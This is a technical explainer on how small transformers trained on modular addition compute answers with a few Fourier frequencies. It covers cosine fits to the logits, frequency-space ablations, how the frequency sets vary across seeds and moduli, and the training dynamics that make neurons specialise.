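The products u_k · MLP(a, b) and v_k · MLP(a, b) are weighted sums of the neurons' activations, two numbers per frequency for each question. The algorithm requires them to be the same multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). Nanda and colleagues computed all ten over the full set of questions and took their two-dimensional Fourier transforms. Three of the results are:

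| Wave over the candidates | Two largest terms | FVE of the sum angle alone |
|---|---|---|
| cos(w_14 c) | 44.6 C_a C_b − 43.6 S_a S_b | 93.2% |
| sin(w_14 c) | 44.1 S_a C_b + 44.1 C_a S_b | 93.5% |
| cos(w_52 c) | 60.5 C_a C_b − 65.5 S_a S_b | 97.4% |

These are the two terms of the angle-addition identities, with the right signs and nearly equal coefficients. The last column shows how well a single multiple of the sum angle's cosine or sine, such as 44.1 cos(w_14(a+b)), fits the whole projection. The fit ranges from 93.2% to 98.2% across all ten directions.

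The exact balance in the sine row is weaker evidence than it looks. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of sin(w_k(a−b)), so a network that treats its two inputs alike cannot produce that wave, and the two coefficients have to match. The cosine rows are the real test, because cos(w_k(a−b)) is unchanged by the swap. The first row equals

44.1 cos(w_14(a+b)) + 0.5 cos(w_14(a−b)),

so the difference angle is almost absent. The imbalance is largest at frequency 52, where the difference term has a coefficient of −2.5 against 63.0 for the sum. Even there it holds less than 0.2% of the variance of the two terms together. Most of the unexplained variance must therefore lie in smaller waves that the published table omits.

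The cosine and sine projections also have to match each other in size. If they have sizes A and B, their contribution to the logits is

½(A + B) cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + ½(A − B) cos(w_k(a+b+c)).

The second wave peaks at the negative of the sum and does not contribute to the answer. It has the same form as one of the noise terms that He and colleagues derive for each neuron. In the mainline network, A and B differ by at most about 2%, so the unwanted wave is about 1% as large as the useful one. Across four more runs with the same settings but different seeds, the fits range from 92.7% to 99.3%. In one of these runs, the two sizes at frequency 40 are 98.2 and 81.3, so the unwanted wave is 9% as large as the useful one.

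### Why this is stronger evidence than periodicity

A periodic pattern in the attention weights or the neurons shows which waves are present, but a network that subtracted its inputs would show much the same waves. Projecting the activations onto u_k and v_k gives more specific evidence of addition. These directions are computed from the output weights alone, without using a or b, so sums are not built into their definition any more than differences are. The activations come from the layers before W_L. They carry cos(w_k(a+b)) along u_k, the direction that writes cos(w_k c), and sin(w_k(a+b)) along v_k, the direction that writes sin(w_k c), as step 3 requires.

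The projections also differ sharply from the activity of individual neurons. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines the Fourier fraction as the share of the hidden features' variation that remains after averaging each feature over all pairs with the same sum. For the ideal ReLU neuron described earlier, it would be about 11%, since most of that neuron's activity consists of waves in a or b alone. Along u_k and v_k, the sum angle accounts for over 93% of the variation. The irrelevant waves must therefore largely cancel in the mainline network too.

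The network's accuracy makes this result less impressive. If the logits contain only five frequencies, the correct answer can have the highest logit by a wide margin on every question only if most of the five waves peak near it. Given this W_L, a network that answers correctly and confidently almost has to carry the sum angles along these directions, so the sparsity of W_L is the more surprising finding.

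The model can still be accurate if the size of each wave varies from question to question. If all the unexplained variance came from changes in size, the standard deviation of the size would be 27% of its average for the worst of the ten projections and 14% for the best. The waves are therefore fairly steady, though less constant than in the ideal algorithm.

### Five cosines for 1.4 million logits

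The logits can also be analysed without reference to the neurons. For each candidate c, the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logit over a and b has 12,769 components. Nanda and colleagues computed the norm of each component over the 113 candidates and found 20 significant ones, which are the four same-frequency products at each of the five key frequencies. Products of different frequencies and waves in a single input are negligible. The norms discard signs, so it takes a further step to show that the products combine into functions of the sum angle.

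That step is to fit the algorithm's own formula,

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)),

by least squares. There are 113³ = 1,442,897 logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, and five adjustable numbers. The fit explains 95% of the variance. The five cosines are orthogonal over the full set of logits, so each α_k depends only on its own frequency, and adding a sixth would leave the others unchanged. The choice of frequencies is also a kind of fitting, but it came from W_L and there are only about 3.8 million ways to pick 5 frequencies out of 56.

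The 95% can be compared with the result for a network that gives the right answer one score and every other answer the same lower score. That network would also be accurate, but its logits would contain all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, so five cosines would explain only 5/56, or 9%, of them. This is a fairer comparison than 1.4 million random numbers, of which five fixed directions would explain almost nothing, because random logits would not give correct answers.

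The published projections also indicate the sizes of the weights. Their coefficients appear to assume answer waves scaled to length 1. If so, dividing them by √(113/2), about 7.5, gives weights of roughly 5.9, 5.6, 5.9, 8.9 and 8.5 for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These add up to about 35, which supports this interpretation because it is close to the total of 34 that reproduced the network's loss when all five weights were equal. Because frequencies 42 and 52 have larger weights, the wrong answers with the highest logits are off by 22, rather than by 16 as with equal weights. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the fit throughout training, their plot showed each of the five coefficients growing gradually.

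Part of the missing 5% is probably variation in the size of the waves. Another part may come from the skip connection around the MLP, which W_L leaves out. The skip connection accounts for less than 3% of the variance of the logits in most of the constant-attention networks of *Modular addition without black-boxes*. The missing 5% does not seem to help the mainline network, whose loss falls when the fit replaces its logits.

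The fit can be much worse in networks that still generalise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same kind of regression for networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 31. The cosines explain 57% of the variance after ordinary training with the Adam optimiser, and 42% when the researchers equalised the size of each neuron's learning signal. Both kinds of network answer over 97% of held-out pairs correctly. In the ordinary networks, the part of the logits that the cosines don't explain correlates at only 0.235 between networks trained from different starting weights, so there is little sign of a second shared computation.

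A close fit to plain cosines is also limited evidence against the Pizza algorithm, since plain cosines explain 81% of even pure Pizza logits. A better test is to add the Pizza waves to the regression and check whether the fit improves. In the modulo-31 networks, this improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits.

### Trigonometric and memorised logits

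The cosine fit became a way to measure how far a network has moved from memorising its examples to using the algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the fit to other groups, which are sets with a rule for combining two elements into a third. They replaced the cosines with functions called characters, which for modular addition are 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)). For the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, two characters correlated with the logits at 0.509 and 0.767. Characters are orthogonal, so the squares of these correlations add, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues call this a black-box check because it needs only the network's outputs. A poor fit can show that the logits have the wrong form for the algorithm, but a good fit doesn't show which internal steps produced them.

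Varma and colleagues turned the method into a way of splitting the logits in two. They place all 113³ logits in one long vector Z. For each frequency they build a vector of the same length from the values of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) and scale it to length 1, giving Ẑ_k. The trigonometric logits are the projection of Z onto these vectors, and the memorisation logits are whatever is left:

Z_T = Σ_k (Z · Ẑ_k) Ẑ_k, for k = 1, …, 56

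Z_M = Z − Z_T.

Summing over all 56 frequencies avoids having to know the key frequencies in advance. The correct answer's logit in each part measures that part's strength. In one training run, the trigonometric logit had overtaken the memorised one by about step 1,500, but the test loss began to fall only around step 3,500.

The split assumes that only two mechanisms matter for the loss, that the algorithm contributes nothing outside the 56 cosines, and that memorisation contributes nothing inside them. The last assumption fails in a predictable way. A pure lookup table that gives the right answer a score of 1 on the 30% of pairs in its training set, and scores everything else 0, contains no trigonometry. But about 30% of its squared norm falls in Z_T because the table overlaps with the 56 cosines. If the table covered every pair, the share would be 99%.

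This matters for one way Varma and colleagues used the split. To obtain networks without memorisation, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the logit norm was trigonometric. A lookup table covering 95% of the pairs would pass that check. Testing it on held-out pairs would detect it, because it would fail on them. So would checking its frequencies, because its logits would be spread evenly over all 56.

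The assumption about the algorithm can also fail. If a network's logits were pure Pizza logits, 19% of their variance would be counted as memorisation, or 43% in the ordinary modulo-31 networks.

Varma and colleagues describe their measures as an imperfect proxy. They expected the split to overstate the trigonometric part when both mechanisms are present, because both favour the correct answer on training pairs. They saw large negative memorisation logits for correct training answers in networks that had only partly generalised, and thought this overlap was the likely cause. They also note that the loss depends on the gap between the correct answer's logit and the others, which the correct logit alone does not capture.

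## Ablations in frequency space

Five cosines fit the mainline network's logits closely, but the network's answers could still depend on the small part of the logits that the cosines miss. To check this, Nanda and colleagues deleted waves from the logits and measured the loss again. They also replaced parts inside the network with the formulas that describe them.

### Editing the logits

For one candidate c, the logits for all 12,769 questions form a 113 × 113 grid L_c. The ablation has four steps:

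1. Transform the grid into frequencies, F_c = B L_c Bᵀ, where B is the matrix of waves introduced earlier.
2. Set the chosen entries of F_c to zero.
3. Transform back with Bᵀ F_c B.
4. Do the same for the other 112 candidates and compute the loss from the edited logits.

The waves are orthonormal, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that the published code writes out each wave in a and b and projects onto it, rather than calling a library Fourier transform. Both methods give the same result.

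Each frequency has eight non-constant components in the grid: four first-order waves and four products. The five key frequencies therefore have 40 components, including 20 products. Nanda and colleagues keep all 40 when they ablate the finished network, and the figure of 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ comes from this version. For their restricted loss, they keep only the 20 products and the constant. They use this loss, along with an excluded loss computed with the key frequencies removed, to follow the algorithm through training. The choice between 40 and 20 components should matter little, because Nanda and Lieberum found that the first-order waves cancel in the logits. The 20 products still include the difference angles, and the sum angles alone take up only ten directions.

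Deleting the key frequencies tests whether they are necessary, and keeping only those frequencies tests whether they are sufficient. A lookup table shows why both tests are useful. Suppose it gives the right answer a logit of 20 and every other answer 0. Its loss is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, close to the mainline network's, but its logits contain all 56 frequencies equally. Deleting the five key frequencies would raise its loss only to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, while keeping only those five would raise it to about 3.1, although every answer would still be right. In a network that runs the Fourier algorithm on five frequencies, deleting those five should raise the loss far more than deleting all the others.

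### Removing one key frequency

Nanda and colleagues plot the loss after deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn. Deleting any key frequency raises the loss significantly, and deleting any other frequency does not raise it. Balcells gives numbers for a similar test on what appears to be the same network. He removes the contribution of one frequency's neurons at a time, which is nearly equivalent because each group of neurons writes only its own frequency to the logits.

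We can check the algorithm's formula against these results. Each prediction below is the loss computed from the ideal score after dropping one frequency and keeping the other four, using the weights that the published projections imply.

| Frequency removed | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Offset of the closest wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.00020 | 0.00008 | 22 |
| 35 | 0.00046 | 0.00027 | 24 |
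| 41 | 0.0019 | 0.0011 | 48 |
| 42 | 0.0052 | 0.0028 | 39 |
| 52 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 16 |

The predictions are all somewhat low, but they are within a factor of 2.5 of the measurements and rank the frequencies correctly. None of them uses the ablation results, so I think this agreement is better evidence for the formula than another close fit to the logits would be. Frequency 52 matters most because it accounts for most of the suppression of answers that are wrong by 16.

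Removing one key frequency raises the network's very low loss but leaves most of its answers correct. When the network answers wrongly, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so that question adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss. A mean loss of 0.024 therefore means that at most 3.5% of the answers are wrong. Without frequency 14, at most three of the 12,769 answers are wrong. He and colleagues describe a trained network as taking a majority vote across frequencies, and here four of the five are usually enough to produce the right answer.

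### Removing all of them

Nanda and colleagues ran both tests on four more networks with the same settings and different random seeds:

| Seed | Original loss | Key frequencies removed | Only key frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

In all four networks, this is the opposite of the lookup table's pattern. The key frequencies are jointly necessary, and alone they give a loss about a quarter to a third of the original.

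Losses between 6.5 and 11 are worse than chance, since uniform guessing gives 4.73. At these losses, the network typically gives the right answer less probability than uniform guessing would. A loss of 11 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.00002 on the right answer.

The loss can exceed ln 113, the loss from uniform guessing, even if the network isn't biased against the right answer. Suppose the leftover logits have a standard deviation of σ and are unrelated to the right answer. If they are roughly normally distributed, the expected loss is about ln 113 + σ²/2, so a σ of only about 2 is enough to produce a loss of 6.5 to 6.8. The original logits varied more than this, but their variation favoured the right answer.

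### Replacements throughout the mainline network

The table lists the other interventions on the mainline network, roughly in the order of the computation. The last column converts each change in loss into the equivalent change in the right answer's lead over every wrong answer. When the loss is very low, it is approximately the sum of e^(−lead) over the wrong answers, so adding x to every lead divides the loss by e^x.

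| Intervention | Test loss | Equivalent change in every gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Attention heads set to zero | 24.3 | – |
| Skip connection around attention set to zero | 19.1 | – |
| Attention sigmoid replaced with a straight line | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.13 |
| 433 neurons replaced with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Neurons restricted to sum-angle terms | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.5 |
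| Activations projected onto the ten W_L directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.7 |
| Activations projected onto all other directions | 5.27 | – |
| Skip connection around the MLP set to its average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.1 |
| Skip connection around the MLP set to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.3 |
| Logits restricted to the 40 key-frequency components | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.2 |
| Logits replaced with the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | +1.6 |

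The changes in loss near 10⁻⁷ reflect small changes in the logits, even where the loss falls by 77% or nearly quadruples. With the published weights, the correct answer's logit is about 18 higher than the next-highest logits, and none of these loss changes corresponds to a change of much more than 9% in that gap. Multiplying every logit by 1.1 would cut the loss by a factor of about six without changing any answers. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes the same effect during training.

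Interventions with a loss below 10⁻⁶ cannot have caused any errors. Each wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so one mistake in 12,769 questions would raise the average to at least 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. For these rows, accuracy is 100% before and after the intervention, and the loss measures only how much probability the network gives the correct answers.

The two rows for neuron activations differ in how much they remove. The polynomials keep nearly everything a single-frequency neuron does, so a loss change of 3% mainly confirms that the fit missed nothing important. Restricting the neurons to sum-angle terms discards most of their activity, since Balcells found that these terms make up only 10% to 20% of the variance of the activations. The network still becomes more confident in the right answers, which is strong evidence that the rest of the neurons' activity is a by-product of how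 ReLU forms the products.

Balcells ran a related test in which he restricted each single-frequency neuron to the constant and the eight components of its own frequency, and left the other 79 neurons unchanged. The loss over all pairs fell from 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷. When he also deleted the 79 neurons, it rose to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶. By the same bound, the network still answered every question correctly without those neurons, so they only make it somewhat more confident.

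The projections onto W_L are weaker evidence than they look. The ten directions account for almost all of W_L, so anything outside them has little effect on the logits, and removing the ten directions was bound to leave the network near chance. The result of 5.27 confirms the earlier decomposition of W_L and adds only that the small remainder doesn't help.

### Why deleting components lowers the loss

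The loss is an average of exponentials, so questions with a small lead dominate it. Suppose the right answer leads by 14 on one question and by 18 on another, with a single rival each time. The losses are about 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which average 4.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the lead were 16 on both questions, the mean lead would be the same, but the average loss would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the variation therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

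The ideal algorithm produces the same logit gaps for every question, while the real network's gaps vary. Replacing the network's logits with the five cosines removes this variation and keeps the average. If the variation were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.8 would account for the whole fall in loss from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. That is about 10% of the gap between the correct answer and the closest wrong answers, which is plausible given how much the waves seem to vary in size.

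Some of the variation may be left over from memorisation. If Balcells's loss over all pairs and the test loss of Nanda and colleagues come from the same network, its loss on the training pairs must be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the test loss, so the network is still more confident on pairs it trained on. But the five cosines give a lower loss than the network reaches even on its training pairs, so memorisation can't be the only source. The difference-angle factor and the imperfect cancellation between neurons probably also contribute.

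Balcells says that the lower loss fails to disprove the hypothesis. It does not prove that the deleted part was noise and the explanation is right, because an exact description of the network would leave the loss unchanged. A replacement that divides the loss by five departs from the network's behaviour about as much as one that multiplies it by five. The improvement does show that the deleted components, taken together, were not helping the network to answer.

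Balcells also reports that when he keeps only the sum-angle terms, the loss is the same on the training pairs as on all pairs. He takes this as a sign that only the general solution uses these terms. However, logits that depend only on a + b are the same for a training pair as for any other pair with the same sum, so the two losses would be nearly equal in any case.

### A conflict between two figures

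Keeping only the sum-angle part of the logits gives Balcells a loss of 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, far below any loss in the table. That value is hard to reconcile with the 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ that Nanda and colleagues report for the five fitted cosines.

His version gives each candidate its own coefficients, whereas the cosine fit treats all candidates alike. If one adds the same number to every sum and every candidate, does this for all 113 possible numbers, includes the mirror images, and averages the resulting logits, the average is the five-cosine fit, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so this averaging cannot raise the mean loss. The cosine fit should therefore have a loss of at most 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, but the reported value is 45 times higher.

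The weights implied by the published projections give a loss of about 9 × 10⁻⁸, which supports the higher figure. A loss near 10⁻⁹ would require weights about a quarter larger. The difference may come from how one of the calculations scales its waves. It does not affect the accuracy or the direction of the result, but the claim that the loss falls more than a hundredfold needs checking.

### Attention heads and skip connections

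Setting all the attention heads to zero gives the highest loss in the table, 24.3. Without them, no information about a or b reaches the "=" position, and the network produces the same 113 logits for every question. Each residue is the answer to exactly 113 questions, so accuracy over the full set is 1/113, or 0.9%. The loss is far above 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing, because the fixed logits strongly favour some answers over others.

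At the "=" position, the skip connection around attention carries only the constant vector x_2, yet setting it to zero raises the loss to 19.1. This is probably because x_2 acts as an extra bias for the MLP neurons and shifts the point at which each ReLU switches on. Setting x_2 to its average would change nothing, because it never varies. Nanda and colleagues are right that the network needs this connection, but the increase in loss measures the effect of pushing the neurons away from their usual inputs, not the effect of removing a step in the algorithm.

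The skip connection around the MLP does carry information about the inputs, and both versions of its ablation raise the loss by similar amounts. Nanda and colleagues repeated the version with averages in other set-ups, and measured the results over all pairs:

| Set-up | Loss before | Loss after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different shares of training data | 1.83 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 100%, 100% |
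| Modulus 109 | 1.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 100%, 100% |
| Modulus 53 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100%, 100% |
| Two layers | 0.020 | 0.046 | 99.6%, 98.7% |
| Dropout of 0.5 | 0.0047 | 0.0036 | 100%, 100% |
| Dropout of 0.2 | 0.215 | 0.205 | 99.7%, 99.7% |

Each row is an average over several networks. The connection noticeably affects accuracy only in the two-layer transformers. Their error rate roughly triples, from 0.4% to 1.3%, so leaving the connection out of the analysis is less safe for them.

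### What editing the logits cannot test

The logits are the network's final output, so editing them does not change any earlier computation. Two networks with the same logits would give the same results under every ablation of this kind, even if their attention heads and neurons worked differently. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* similarly notes that analyzing W_L shows that the sum is present by the end of the network, but not how the network computes it.

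For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms can both pass the necessity and sufficiency tests, since both build their logits from waves at a few frequencies. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that networks of the two types are more alike than one would expect from their names, citing their embeddings and neuron inputs as well as their logits.

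Interventions earlier in the network can test more, because they change steps that the network actually performs. One example is replacing the attention sigmoid with a line. Another would be fixing the attention of heads 0 and 2 at one half, to test whether the products they form matter, given that the MLP can form its own.

Ablating the logits could mislead us about frequency 31. Deleting it from the logits does no harm, but the same would be true if the neurons of frequency 41 used it as the correction suggested earlier. Testing this would require deleting frequency 31 from the embedding and rerunning the rest of the network.

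## Which frequencies appear, and how widely the algorithm recurs

The mainline network's five key frequencies are specific to that training run. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings but different random seeds, and each learned a different set. In the table, the total weight is the sum of the α_k in the logits, estimated from the published projections in the same way as for the mainline network.

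| Network | Key frequencies | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mainline | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 35 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 47 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 79 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 46 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 46 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each appear in two networks. Five random sets of these sizes would have about 2.8 such matches on average, so the overlap looks like chance.

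All five networks have nearly the same test loss, but those with fewer frequencies have larger weights, as the gap formula predicts. For seed 2, the estimated weights give a smallest gap of 17.5 and a loss of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, close to the 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ measured when only the network's key frequencies remain.

### Other data fractions, depths and moduli

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 networks from other set-ups. The second-to-last column of the table gives how much of the variance in the logits is explained by the cosines of a+b−c. The last column gives how much of the variance in the neuron activity read by W_L is explained, on average, by the sum angle. Dropout sets each neuron to zero with the stated probability at every training step, and here it replaced weight decay.

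| Set-up | Networks | Key frequencies in each | Logits explained | Neuron projections explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% of pairs in training | 6 | 2–5 | 63.9–99.0% | 83.3–98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% | 71.9–95.2% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% | 90.2–98.3% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% | 94.7–98.1% |
| Dropout of 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% | 85.6–88.9% |
| Dropout of 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% | 65.0–71.4% |

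Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalises when trained with weight decay uses some variation of the Fourier algorithm. The algorithm does not depend on grokking, because networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs still learn it and generalise without a delay. With the smaller modulus, P = 53, networks never generalised at the usual weight decay of 1, but they did at 5. The researchers suggest that 53 × 53 pairs are so easy to memorise that networks need stronger weight decay to learn the general solution.

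Among the networks trained with weight decay, the one with the worst fit was trained on 80% of the pairs. Its listed frequencies are 38 and 41, and their cosines explain only 63.9% of the variance of its logits. Yet its test loss is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the sum angles explain 94.1% of the projected neuron activity. To reach that loss with two cosines alone, their weights would have to add up to about 180, five times the mainline total, because an answer that is wrong by 3 is only one step from the sum at frequency 38 and ten steps away at frequency 41.

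A third frequency missing from the list could explain both figures. If a network used three equally strong cosines, a fit with two of them could explain at most 67% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues discuss the dropout networks but not this one, so this explanation is a guess. Adding the other 54 frequencies to the regression would test it.

The projections vary unusually widely in the networks trained on 40% and 50% of the pairs. They average 83.3% and 85.2%, with standard deviations of 26 and 28 percentage points. One badly fitting direction in each network, with the rest near 94%, would produce numbers like these, so each network may compute one sine or cosine poorly or by another method.

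The analysis of the two-layer networks covers only the final layer's neurons, so it doesn't show what the first layer contributes. The paper also reports inconsistent accuracies for these networks, above 99.95% on test pairs in one place and an average of 99.6% over all pairs in another.

The dropout networks differ most from the mainline pattern. One uses nine frequencies, and the Gini coefficients of their embeddings are only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with at least 0.55 for the networks with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that these networks had not trained for long enough and that dropout requires redundancy. The second explanation fits the mechanism, since losing random neurons upsets the balance of phases that cancels unwanted waves. The lack of weight decay may matter too, because nothing then shrinks the parts of the embedding that the network doesn't use. A less sparse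 embedding is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the algorithm. The poor logit fits at a dropout of 0.2 are a more serious discrepancy, although those networks still answer about 99.6% of test pairs correctly.

### Why no frequency is special

Relabelling the residues shows why the choice of frequencies varies. When P is prime, renaming every residue n as rn modulo P, for a fixed non-zero r, keeps the addition table correct because ra + rb = r(a+b). A wave of frequency k over the new names is a wave of frequency rk over the old ones, reduced modulo P and folded back into the range from 1 to (P−1)/2. For any two frequencies in this range, some r turns one into the other.

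Multiplying by 8, for example, turns the mainline set {14, 35, 41, 42, 52} into {1, 54, 11, 3, 36}. Reordering the columns of the embedding and the rows of the unembedding to match gives a network with exactly the same loss over all pairs. Training has the same symmetry, because the starting weights and training pairs are chosen at random without regard to residue, and the optimiser's update rule is the same for every residue. Over many seeds, each frequency should therefore appear equally often.

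McCracken and colleagues checked this with 100,000 random seeds on networks without attention. For the prime modulus 89, each of the 44 frequencies appeared about 10,000 times. The symmetry implies a flat histogram here, so the result mainly confirms that the experiment was unbiased. Their histogram for 91 was also flat, which is more informative because 91 = 7 × 13. Relabelling cannot turn frequency 7 into frequency 1, so training could have produced one more often than the other.

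Networks trained on other composite moduli can behave differently. In 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, McCracken and colleagues found a preference for frequencies that share a factor with 66. Frequencies 22 and 33, which determine the answer's remainder after division by 3 and by 2, also needed fewer neurons than the others.

The symmetry doesn't make all combinations equally likely. Relabelling divides the 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies into about 68,000 groups of 56, and training may favour some groups over others. McCracken and colleagues found one such bias in the networks for modulus 91, where frequencies 1 and 4 are less common when frequency 2 is present.

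A frequency and its double make a poor pair because they leave a small margin between the right answer and the closest wrong one. A wrong answer one step from the sum at frequency k is only two steps away at frequency 2k, so the second circle barely helps to rule it out. Modulo 113, frequencies 1 and 2 with equal weights give a margin of 0.008, compared with 0.15 for frequencies 38 and 41. The 16 networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with P = 113 and weight decay contain two such pairs. About three would be expected if the frequencies were random, but 16 networks are too few to test whether these pairs are rarer than chance.

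### Competition inside each neuron

Symmetry explains why the outcome is random, but not how a neuron that starts with a mixture of all frequencies ends up with one. He and colleagues derived an explanation for their two-layer network with squared activations and small starting weights. Early in training, the outputs are so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. If these probabilities are treated as equal, each neuron evolves independently of the others, and so does each frequency within a neuron.

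Take one frequency in one neuron. Let x be the amplitude of its wave in the input weights and y the amplitude in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment 2φ − ψ, where φ is the input phase and ψ the output phase. A trained neuron has D = 0, because its output phase is twice its input phase. The early dynamics are approximately

dx/dt = 2P x y cos D

dy/dt = P x² cos D

dD/dt = −P (4y − x²/y) sin D.

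When D is small, cos D is close to 1 and both amplitudes grow. When D is more than a quarter turn from zero, cos D is negative and both amplitudes shrink at first. Larger output amplitudes also generally make D approach zero faster, so alignment and growth reinforce each other.

The growth is faster than exponential, so a small lead becomes a large one. With D = 0 and x = √2 y, the equations reduce to dy/dt = 2P y². If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, it will be twice as large as the other once it has grown tenfold, and 11 times as large once it has grown a hundredfold, provided the weights are still small enough for the approximation to hold.

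He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. They prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates. When the amplitudes differ, a larger starting amplitude also helps a frequency dominate. They traced this process in a network for modulus 23 and compared final amplitudes across a range of starting amplitudes and misalignments.

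The account fits the specialisation of single neurons well, but it cannot explain why the mainline network has only five frequencies. If each of the network's 433 single-frequency neurons had settled independently on one of 56 frequencies, the chance of a given frequency going unused would be about 0.0004. Nearly all 56 would appear, as all 11 do in He and colleagues' own network.

Something must therefore make neurons in the transformer share frequencies. For moduli from 59 to 66, McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention that read one-hot inputs directly. With one hidden layer, these networks learned all the available frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the number to a handful. The embedding and the extra layers are therefore likely candidates for the cause, though McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why either reduces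 the number.

One possible reason is that an embedding or an earlier layer supplies the same signals to many neurons. Once a few neurons strengthen a frequency in the embedding, every other neuron receives more of it, which would make those still developing more likely to adopt the same frequency. Weight decay would add to the effect, because neurons that share a frequency also share the penalty on its embedding directions. The equations of He and colleagues leave out this interaction because their derivation treats the neurons as separate.

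### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues use a geometric argument to estimate that about ln P random frequencies are enough to give a network a useful margin.

1. Take m frequencies f_1, …, f_m and a wrong answer that is off by d. At each frequency, the answer is f_i d/P turns away from the sum. Collect these m numbers into a point in m-dimensional space.

2. The wrong answer scores well only if all m numbers are close to whole numbers. Near the peak, 1 − cos(2πt) is about 2π²t², so the gap is roughly 2π² times the squared distance from the point to the nearest point with whole-number coordinates.

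3. Call the margin too small if the gap is below δm, a fraction δ of the right answer's score. This happens when the distance is less than √(δm/(2π²)). For random frequencies, the probability is at most the volume of a ball with that radius,

   V = (δm/(2π))^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1),

   where Γ extends the factorial to fractions.

4. Offsets d and −d give the same gap, so there are about P/2 offsets to check. The chance that any of them fails is at most about (P/2)V.

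5. Stirling's approximation for Γ gives V ≈ (eδ/π)^(m/2). For the earlier choice of δ = π/e³, this is e^(−m).

The estimated chance of failure is (P/2)e^(−m), where P is the modulus and m is the number of frequencies. Each extra frequency divides this estimate by e, while the number of offsets grows only in proportion to P. The estimate equals one half when m = ln P.

The parabola makes the estimate too optimistic because it overstates the gap away from the peak. Adding the probabilities for all offsets has the opposite effect because it counts some failures more than once. Trained networks also adjust their weights and seem to avoid some bad combinations, which the argument leaves out.

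The networks of Nanda and colleagues provide a rough independent check. Their 11 one-layer networks with P = 113 and weight decay have 3.8 listed frequencies on average (ln P = 4.7), the five with P = 109 have 4.2 (ln P = 4.7), and the five with P = 53 have 3.2 (ln P = 4.0). The counts are a little lower than ln P and grow far more slowly than P.

McCracken and colleagues tested a much wider range of moduli, from 3 to 4,999 in networks without attention and from 7 to 4,013 in transformers with either constant or learned attention. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and other composite numbers. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies in all three types of network.

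As the modulus grew in these experiments, the networks also became wider and the learning rate and weight decay fell. The share of pairs used for training varied too. McCracken and colleagues report that wider and deeper networks learn fewer frequencies. The curves are good evidence of slow growth under settings that train well, but they don't isolate the effect of the modulus.

### One description for several networks

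McCracken and colleagues use the logarithmic count to propose a common description of networks for modular addition, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder selects a set of evenly spaced residues modulo 91, called a coset, and the two cosets share only 10.

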